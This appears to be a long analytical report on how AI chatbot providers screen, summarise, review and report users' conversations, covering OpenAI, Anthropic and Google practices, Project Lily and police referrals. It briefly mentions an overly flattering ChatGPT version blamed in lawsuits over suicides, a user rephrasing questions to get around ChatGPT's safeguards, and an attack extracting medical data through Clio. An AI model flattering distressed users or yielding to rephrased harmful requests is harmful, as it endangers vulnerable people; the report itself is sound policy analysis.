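Software that scores each conversation separately may miss the link between a question about poison and an earlier one about an uncle's heart tablets. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a way to make such connections using "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them to adjust its answers, for example by calming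 the user down or leaving out dangerous details. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether the notes can also trigger a flag or whether reviewers can read them.

In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, the gains were 16% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult and did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still gets such cases wrong. To check for side effects, OpenAI compared ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, and users showed no meaningful preference.

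Safety summaries are more intrusive than checks on single messages. Software can score a message without keeping anything, but a summary is a new record about the user, and it concerns things that many people would least like a company to remember. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time", but its announcement doesn't specify how long or mention any way for users to see or correct them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note mistook a villain's threat for the novelist's own, the error could affect how ChatGPT treated her in later conversations.

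Long-term monitoring also gives harmless users more chances to be flagged by mistake. At the false-flag rate in the example, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would receive one false flag a year on average. A crime novelist might get dozens, because her subject keeps setting off the same classifier, while an accountant might never get one. If the provider treated the novelist's repeated flags as a worrying pattern, it would be counting the same classifier error many times.

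### Clio and the search for patterns

Anthropic has developed a different kind of tool, Clio, which summarises and groups large numbers of conversations so that staff can see what people are doing without reading what each person wrote (Tamkin et al.).

Clio first uses a small, cheap model to read each conversation and answer a set question about it, such as what the user wants. The model leaves private details out of its answer. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar answers. Another model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad category such as writing to a narrow one such as formulaic text for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

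When Clio is used for research, it also protects privacy by discarding groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still includes private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations, using another model to assess the results. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation, compared with about 1.5% after the first summaries. The model detected none in the final group descriptions.

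Outside tests have produced conflicting results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify real users from results that Anthropic planned to publish, and could not. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues think a privacy audit should assume a more capable attacker.

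Misuse scanning lacks some of these protections. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff have access. A promise that Clio shows only anonymous patterns is therefore true of the research version but not of the safety version, which can lead to users losing their accounts.

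Clio is particularly good at finding coordinated abuse. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio also exposed accounts using an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules at the time forbade.

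Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts on the basis of a Clio group, which is sensible because the group descriptions can be exaggerated. Its guidance for outside researchers warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. If researchers ask the model what is wrong with each conversation, it will find something wrong with all of them, so Anthropic recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer.

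Anthropic (2026), reporting on a trial with three outside research groups, acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the underlying conversations. Each group used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. When the studies found groups of users breaking its rules, Anthropic passed the summarised data to its Safeguards team, as it does with its own research.

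Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio can't find rare behaviour, even if extremely dangerous, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations. It might expose a hundred accounts producing spam but would miss a single user asking how to poison a relative.

### What screening has caught

Providers' published threat reports also deal mainly with organised groups. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, with activities including scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported bans on two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres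 for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found attracted little or no attention.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases of more serious harm among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group with apparent links to the Russian state used Claude for espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It bulk-copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

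These reports show that serious criminals use chatbots and that providers can identify some of them. They are weaker evidence for screening everyone, because some investigations start with information from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian network running investment and romance scams. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. In the ShinyHunters cases, the gang had already stolen some victims' data by the time it was discovered. Screening may still have limited the damage, but the reports don't give enough information to say by how much.

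The number of closed accounts is much larger. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 690,000 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so the later figure isn't a count of dangerous people. These figures also don't show how many harmless conversations its software flagged.

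### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US law treats child sexual abuse material differently from other misuse. A company that becomes aware of suspected material on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports on to the police. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The law does not require companies to search for any of this, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. A company that scans will therefore find more cases that it must report than one that does not.

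OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to screen conversations for abuse material. OpenAI reports uploads of this material and requests to generate it, and immediately bans the accounts responsible. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up about 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. These figures don't show which company's users behave worse, because the services differ in size and in what they let people create.

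These totals don't show the number of offenders either. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one picture, and its total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases. The national figures are even easier to misread. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. But more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data for training AI models, and Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Among the rest, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

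Some companies' reports are hard to act on. NCMEC named xAI and Character Technologies, the companies behind Grok and Character.AI, among those whose reports in 2025 mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened. xAI's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

The law also makes screening harder to test. OpenAI points out that using abuse material, even simulated material, to check a model's safeguards is illegal, and it wants legislation to protect responsible testing. Until such a law passes, providers will find it harder to learn how often their systems miss abuse material or flag innocent content.

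### What a wrongful flag costs

Classifiers can flag harmless conversations for surprising reasons. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for groups of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged but that a second model rated harmless. They found people asking for help with their CVs, possibly flagged because CVs contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also found programmers asking about security and networks, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons whose notes on a monster's fighting strength the classifiers had flagged as dangerous.

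Some of the harms of a wrongful flag are hard to see. A security researcher who isn't told that a request was downgraded may conclude that the model isn't very good, and will have no reason to complain. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June 2026 (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that Anthropic would start telling people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns.

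Losing an account is worse, particularly for someone whose work depends on it. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. The reversals confirm that it had banned some people wrongly, but the total can't be worked out from them because most banned users never appealed.

OpenAI permits fictional discussion of violence, but it bans users who try to make ChatGPT write stories that place minors in sexual or abusive situations. It also reports them to NCMEC if apparent abuse material is involved. A novelist writing seriously about child abuse therefore risks far more from a misreading than one writing about poison.

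The best-known wrongful flag predates ChatGPT. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. A Google classifier flagged them, although hash matching would have missed them because they were new. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police opened an investigation.

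The investigator decided that no crime had occurred. By then the father had lost his emails, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which also depended on Google. He sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022.

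## Having people read flagged conversations

OpenAI says automated systems can pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so trained reviewers read what its software flags. A person can often tell that a threat is dialogue for a character in a novel, or that a man who says he'll murder his brother is only annoyed with him.

A reviewer sees only what the user typed or uploaded. The San Francisco father's photographs didn't show that a nurse had asked for them. Human review works best when the missing context is elsewhere in the user's conversations.

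Reviewers would also need about 84 hours to read the 1,009 flagged conversations in the earlier hypothetical, at five minutes each. The second automated check would cut that to under five hours, so better software saves the company money and also means that reviewers read fewer innocent people's conversations.

### Limits on reviewers

OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies, limits the user information they can see, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. Training makes it less likely that two reviewers will treat the same joke differently. Restricted access should stop a reviewer from looking up a former partner, and a secure system makes it harder to take a copy of a conversation home. A confidentiality agreement gives the company grounds to punish a leak, though it can't prevent one.

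A provider can also hide users' names from the people who read conversations. In misuse scanning, a reviewer can decide whether a message is a threat without knowing who wrote it, but someone has to connect it to an account before the company can ban the user. People who rate the chatbot's answers never need the name.

OpenAI's parental controls show how a company can act on a conversation without sharing it. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats. If OpenAI's software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents, but it shares only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe. A provider could apply the same rule to its own staff. The employee who closes an account needs the reviewer's decision and a short reason, but usually not the conversation itself.

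### What three providers allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have people read conversations both to catch misuse and to improve their models. The table combines the companies' statements with the press reports of September 2026.

| Provider | Who reads for misuse | Reading to improve the model | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained reviewers; its help page allows both staff and outside contractors | Contractors rate answers, without seeing usernames | Reading for improvement |
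| Anthropic | Designated members of the Trust & Safety team, where needed to enforce the rules | Reviewers read chats after the company removes account identifiers | Reading for improvement |
| Google | Human reviewers, even when Keep Activity is off | Reviewers read some saved chats | Reading of future chats for improvement, unless the user sends feedback |

Anthropic is the most specific about who reads conversations to check for misuse, since it names a team. OpenAI says more about the conditions its reviewers work under, but it calls them "trained personnel", which could mean employees or contractors.

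The sources disagree about whether Anthropic's setting for model improvement is on by default. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, says that human review applies to users who switch the setting on. Christakis, who compared five chatbots, says that Anthropic, like the others, trains on conversations unless the user opts out. If the setting is on by default, many of the people it covers will never have chosen it.

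### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, 404 Media published Cox's report revealing Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had obtained internal documents and real prompts. Other outlets covered the story within days, but they relied heavily on the same leak, so their coverage adds little independent confirmation. OpenAI did confirm some of the main points in its replies to 404 Media.

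The contractors' job was to improve ChatGPT's answers. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the steps in OpenAI's guide. A reviewer read the user's prompt and briefly summarized what the person seemed to want. The reviewer then compared four possible answers, marked at least three passages in each and explained what was good or bad about them. Finally, the reviewer scored each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly possible to improve).

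Much of the reviewers' work concerned style. They looked for flattery, condescension, too many emojis and what the guidelines called "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). ChatGPT could say it had found information, but not that it liked to cook a dish a certain way "as a chef". Reviewers flagged obvious factual errors but did not otherwise check accuracy. One called the work "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. Reviewers were reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

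Some of these faults are serious. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for contributing to suicides. A company trying to stop its chatbot from agreeing with everything a desperate person says has good reason to study real conversations, because invented ones may not show the same faults.

The reviewers could see whole conversations but not usernames. Before a conversation reached them, it went through Privacy Filter, a model designed to remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details could still get through, and it warns on its page about the filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context (Constantin). Short conversations are a particular problem, presumably because they offer few clues about, for example, whether "Jordan" is a colleague or a country.

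Even a perfect filter for names would leave other clues to a user's identity. Someone who describes being the only vet on a small island, for example, could probably be identified without a name. The reviewers also sometimes saw a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt. According to Constantin, it could include what the person had previously used the chatbot for and where they might live. Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and personal background. The summary may have helped reviewers judge whether an answer suited the user, but it also gave them information that the user hadn't mentioned in the conversation they were reading.

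Users could keep their conversations out of this process by opting out of model improvement in ChatGPT's settings. Many had no reason to look for the option because they didn't know people were reading their conversations. A person who worked with the prompts told Cox, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their chats.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users about human readers. The company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Miranda claims that OpenAI, unlike Google and Anthropic, had never explicitly told users that people read their chats, and notes that the company's privacy policy mentions using personal data to improve its systems but not human review. The claim is too strong for OpenAI's current pages, because the help page on consumer data mentions staff and contractors, though a help page is a poor place to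 disclose something that would surprise so many people.

European law may require more disclosure. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that when an organisation collects people's data, it must inform them about who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. Constantin concludes that removing usernames did not release OpenAI from this duty. That seems right, but the ruling wasn't about OpenAI, and a court would still have to decide whether a general reference to service providers is enough.

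### The lawsuits

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, apparently in response to Cox's report and probably two days after it, on 16 September. They want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

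Two other privacy suits against OpenAI from the same year concern practices that don't depend on a person having read anything. In May, Top Class Actions (2026) reported that Saje Lim had sued the company in a federal court in California for allegedly sharing ChatGPT queries with Meta and Google through technology built into its website. A proposed class action from October accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

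OpenAI's defence in an earlier privacy case suggests how it might answer the suit over contractors. In August, before Cox's report, it argued that a plaintiff had no claim because she had agreed to its terms and privacy policy. It said these "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Even if this argument succeeds, it won't show that users understood what they had agreed to. Someone who reads "third parties" may well think of a company that rents out servers rather than a person marking passages in their conversation about a divorce.

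### Why the purpose did not reassure people

Project Lily's reviewers were rating ChatGPT, not checking its users for misuse. Tech Times UK describes the programme as entirely separate from the safety teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. Yet the coverage presented it as a breach of trust, and at least two users went to court over what looks like the same practice. The distinction understandably didn't help much, though press reports and a lawsuit don't show how most users felt.

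Reading conversations to evaluate a model is in some ways harder to justify than reading them to catch misuse. A misuse reviewer opens a conversation because something in it looked dangerous, even if the flag was wrong. A contractor on Project Lily could be reading an ordinary person's account of an illness to decide whether the answer had too many emojis, though that person had done nothing to attract attention. The benefit went mainly to the product and its future users.

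Project Lily's reviews, however, have much milder consequences for users than misuse reviews do. Nothing in the accounts of Project Lily suggests that a contractor could close an account or call the police, and without a username the contractor would not know whom to report. A misuse review can lead to either. A user who fears punishment has more reason to worry about misuse scanning, while a user who doesn't want a stranger to read about their marriage has reason to object to both. Tech Times UK reported that people routinely asked ChatGPT to keep their secrets. For those people, the harm was done as soon as someone else read the secret.

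It also mattered that people learned about the contractors from a leak rather than from OpenAI. The surveys discussed earlier suggest that notice and anonymisation both affect what users accept, and in this case the notice was easy to miss and the anonymisation was incomplete. A user who has just discovered that one group was unexpectedly reading conversations has little reason to believe a company's assurance that another group reads them only for safety.

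Separating quality review from misuse scanning raises the question of what reviewers should do when they come across a serious threat. Suppose a contractor who is checking answers for flattery finds a detailed plan to kill someone. If the contractor can pass it to the safety team, quality review also works as misuse scanning, on conversations that were never flagged and for users who were never told. If the contractor has to ignore it, the company will have paid someone to read a murder plan and do nothing about it. It is better to let contractors report what they find, but only for grave and specific threats, and the provider should tell users about this in advance.

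### Researchers and their unpublished work

Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 raised a different fear, that an AI company might benefit from ideas scientists typed into its tools. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) covered the dispute. OpenAI denied having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used the company's coding tool, but OpenAI said that prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

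The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

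Neither dispute provides evidence that an employee opened a researcher's conversation. Buckmaster's main complaint was that OpenAI had heard of the work, which can happen without anyone looking at a chat. Scientists also often reach the same result independently, particularly when they work on a well-known problem or search similar data.

But an outsider can't easily check the denials. An idea could pass from a user to a provider because a model was trained on the conversation or because a person read it, and a company has to rule out both. Anthropic's statement addressed both, but its assurance about training is puzzling because its consumer terms allow it to train on conversations from people who haven't opted out. The assurance may have covered only the Copenhagen team's transcripts or the model that made the discovery.

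Misuse scanning makes the researchers' worry more reasonable than it might seem. A classifier that looks for biological weapons could plausibly flag work on a new gene-cutting enzyme, and a reviewer would need to know a lot of biology to see that it was harmless. The people best qualified to clear the conversation may also be the most interested in its contents. A provider that does its own research should keep its safety reviewers apart from its scientists, and any specialist the reviewers consult shouldn't be working on a competing project.

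### When access spreads to new purposes

A more general argument against letting providers read conversations at all underlies both disputes. A system for collecting, storing and opening conversations is expensive to build, but using it for one more purpose costs very little. Each new use looks like a small extension of the last, and users can't see it happen. A company that starts by looking for terrorists might end up reading conversations for product ideas.

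Milder examples already exist. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train its safety models even when the user has opted out of ordinary training, and it passes evidence of rule-breaking from its research studies to its Safeguards team. Neither practice is secret, and both have sensible reasons. If Anthropic could not learn from wrongly flagged conversations, its software would keep making the same mistakes, and reviewers would read the conversations of more innocent people.

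So some reuse of conversations should be allowed, and a good test is whether the new purpose would have justified opening the conversation in the first place. Correcting a classifier that keeps flagging CVs probably passes, if the company removes names and lets few people see the text. Using a conversation to get ahead of a rival mathematician clearly fails. Cheon and colleagues start from a similar principle, that a company must justify any use of a conversation beyond answering the user.

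The test is only useful if somebody applies it before the new use begins, and the team that wants the data is poorly suited to do that. A provider could require a separate privacy team to approve each new purpose in writing. It could also give each group of reviewers a tool that opens only the conversations assigned to them, so that using conversations for a new purpose would require changing the software.

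### Choosing the rules for readers

Employees are usually the better choice for serious misuse cases, because they are easier to train and supervise, and their decisions can lead to someone losing an account. Contractors let a company add readers quickly and cover more languages, but conversations then leave its direct control. The leak behind Cox's report is an example of how confidentiality can fail. It served the public by revealing the programme, but it also exposed real users' prompts to a journalist, which those users had not agreed to either. Contractors have one advantage in the scientists' case, since an outside reviewer is less likely to be working on a rival discovery.

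A summary can be more private than the full conversation, depending on what goes into it. One that reads only "user asks how to obtain a poison for a relative" keeps much of the conversation private, while the memory summaries in Project Lily brought together facts from elsewhere in a person's life. A summary can also be wrong, and it may leave out a joke that would have cleared the user. A reviewer could start with the flagged exchange and a short description, open the surrounding conversation only if the case remained unclear, and ask a supervisor before looking at older chats. Someone should check the summary against the original words before the provider uses it to close an account or refer a user to the police.

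Model evaluation can depend on consent, unlike misuse scanning, because it needs only a sample. If one in a thousand ChatGPT users agreed to let contractors read their conversations, OpenAI could draw on more than 900,000 people. But volunteers may differ from other users. People who talk to ChatGPT about suicide might be especially unlikely to volunteer, and their conversations are among those where a bad answer does the most damage. A provider could ask them separately, pay people to take part or work with patient groups. These methods would be slower and more expensive than an opt-out, but that is reasonable for a programme that reads ordinary people's private conversations to improve a commercial product.

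A provider needs a way to prove that its reviewers follow the rules. The usual tool is an access log, which records who opened which conversation, when and for what stated reason. In its April description of reviewer safeguards, OpenAI mentions secure systems and limited access but no outside check on them. An independent auditor could compare a sample of log entries with the flags that supposedly prompted them, and ask why a reviewer opened an unflagged conversation. The auditor could do most of this without reading the conversations.

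A log would also have been useful to both sides in the scientists' disputes. If Anthropic's records showed that no one had opened the Copenhagen team's transcripts, the company could have let an auditor confirm it instead of asking people to take its word. The log would not have ruled out that the transcripts were used for training, because that requires a separate record of what data went into which model. It also can't show what a reader remembered and later mentioned to a colleague. The company must prevent staff from editing the log and keep it secure, because even a list of whose conversations were flagged for violence could do serious harm if it leaked.

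## Deciding when to tell the police

Once reviewers conclude that a threat looks real, the provider has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI drew criticism in August 2025 for saying that it might report its users, and again within six months for not having reported a user who killed eight people.

### The announcement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) dealt mainly with users in mental distress, but one paragraph explained what the company did when it detected someone planning to harm others. It sent the conversations to a small team that knew its usage policies and could ban accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

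A few days later, Al-Sibai collected responses for the technology site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The responses came from people who chose to comment online, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed, but several of the objections are serious.

Some critics said OpenAI had betrayed people who confided in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for chatbot conversations to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and might use AI to do it. But Altman's comparison doesn't rule out every referral to the police, because therapists can break confidentiality to prevent a killing, and in some places they must.

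Al-Sibai also raised the danger of swatting, making a false report to get armed police to raid somebody's home. A hoaxer could open a ChatGPT account in the victim's name and type threats until OpenAI reported them. A reviewer can check the account's history, since a two-year-old account with a working payment card is harder to fake than a free one opened that morning. But an angry former partner with access to the victim's phone would get past that check. Even without a hoax, finding the right home is difficult because an IP address gives only a general location. The police need to know how the provider identified the person and how sure it is.

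Many readers objected to sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis. "Ah yes involve the police," wrote the novelist John Darnielle. "That'll surely help." Earlier that year, police had killed a man whose delusions involved AI. OpenAI had met part of this objection by not referring self-harm cases to police, but some people who plan to kill others are also suicidal, and officers may still be sent to them.

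Referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. Many new parents have frightening, unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby and no wish to act on them. A chatbot could tell such a parent that these thoughts are common and suggest a doctor. But a parent who fears a visit from the police may avoid that conversation without the provider ever knowing.

Other critics expected the practice to spread. The blogger and AI developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about cooperation between technology companies and US intelligence. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, thought OpenAI's critics were partly responsible for the change. He called it "entirely predictable" after lawsuits and a press campaign that blamed the company for what unwell users did.

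### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already made its best-known decision not to call the police when it published that post. In June 2025, it banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided against it because the conversations did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

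On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes these events and the litigation that followed.

Critics now faulted OpenAI for reporting too little to the police. The company met Canadian federal officials and told the government that it was strengthening its referral criteria, according to *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, in arcanistzed's personal newsletter. In March, about three-quarters of Canadians in the Angus Reid poll wanted a legal duty to report. In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

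The June decision is easy to judge too harshly, because the reviewers didn't know which of the people they had banned over violence would kill someone, and most presumably never did. OpenAI hasn't published how many such accounts it closed that month, so outsiders can't tell how much this one stood out, though the staff debate suggests it did to some of the people who read it.

The threshold itself deserves more of the blame. The shooting came nearly eight months after the ban, so the danger in June probably wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. Although imminence is a sensible test for whether to send officers immediately, it is a poor test for whether to tell anyone outside the company about a user who seems serious about killing people but hasn't chosen a day.

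The ban also made no one safer. The user carried on under another account, and OpenAI lost track of her. A provider that bans someone for planning violence should therefore decide at the same time whether to refer them to the police, record its reasons, and search thoroughly for new accounts in the following months.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) would have had months to interview her, speak to her family and check for guns, but they might have filed the report without acting on it.

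### Looser criteria

In April 2026, OpenAI set out a revised version of its policy. The table compares it with the version of the previous August.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers must find | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| What OpenAI does then | It "may" refer the case | It notifies the police |
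| Whether the user must reveal a target, means and timing | Not addressed | No |
| Who helps with difficult cases | Not addressed | Mental health and behavioural experts |
| Self-harm | No police referral | ChatGPT points the user to help; police referral not addressed |

The most important change in the new criteria is that a reviewer can refer someone who hasn't revealed all three of a plan's target, means and timing. People seldom set out a plan in full, and a reviewer who waits for all three details will miss someone who has described a weapon and a grievance but no date.

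Yet OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which is hard to apply to a threat with no known date. Reviewers could take it to mean that violence might happen soon, or that it will happen soon. Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 might have met the first standard but probably not the second. The policy would be clearer if reviewers used the seriousness of a threat to decide whether to make a referral, and its timing to decide how quickly.

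OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026. It made more than 200 between July and September, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is a little over two a day, or about one in every 4.5 million ChatGPT users if each referral concerned a different person. In the first half of the year, OpenAI reported child sexual abuse material, as the law requires, about 300 times as often.

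These figures suggest that OpenAI isn't passing ordinary arguments and crime fiction to the police in bulk, but they don't show that it chose the right 200 cases. OpenAI gave no count for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

### Two cases that became public

OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support, Rijo found. One was about a farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, and the other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

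The 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) describes what the police regard as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message he claimed that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. Investigators say he also looked into poisons and rephrased questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

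OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case to the state police, which arrested him three days later, on 19 June. The police moved quickly because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th.

Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said officers had corroborated everything the platform gave them. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to suicide. Those objects fit the messages, but they don't prove a plan to kill the boy. Investigators were still examining the man's phone, partly to see whether he had really approached a hired killer, which would make the case against him much stronger.

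The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him because the investigation was taking too long. He wears an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. His lawyer says that he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that everyone would go to prison if that were a crime. Under Brazilian law, an offence normally begins only when someone starts to carry it out, so he may not have committed a crime even if the police were right about the danger.

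OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The police may have saved a child's life or locked up a disturbed man who would have hurt nobody, and the forensic results may not show which.

Rijo reports that the lawyer also accused OpenAI of giving investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the company should change the practice. Without the replies, police can't tell whether an apparent threat was spontaneous, answered a question from the chatbot, or was part of a scene the chatbot proposed.

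In the more straightforward Florida case, a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and he noted places where she spent time. In his messages, he also threatened to sexually assault her and harm her family, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). A court later sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

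Both men had identified a victim, and both apparently had a deadline days or weeks away, so OpenAI could have referred them under the rule it announced in August 2025. Their cases are good examples of why a provider should sometimes call the police, but they don't show what the looser criteria have added. To show that, OpenAI would need to describe a referral in which the user didn't mention a target or a date and the police found a real plan.

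### Telling a parent or a friend

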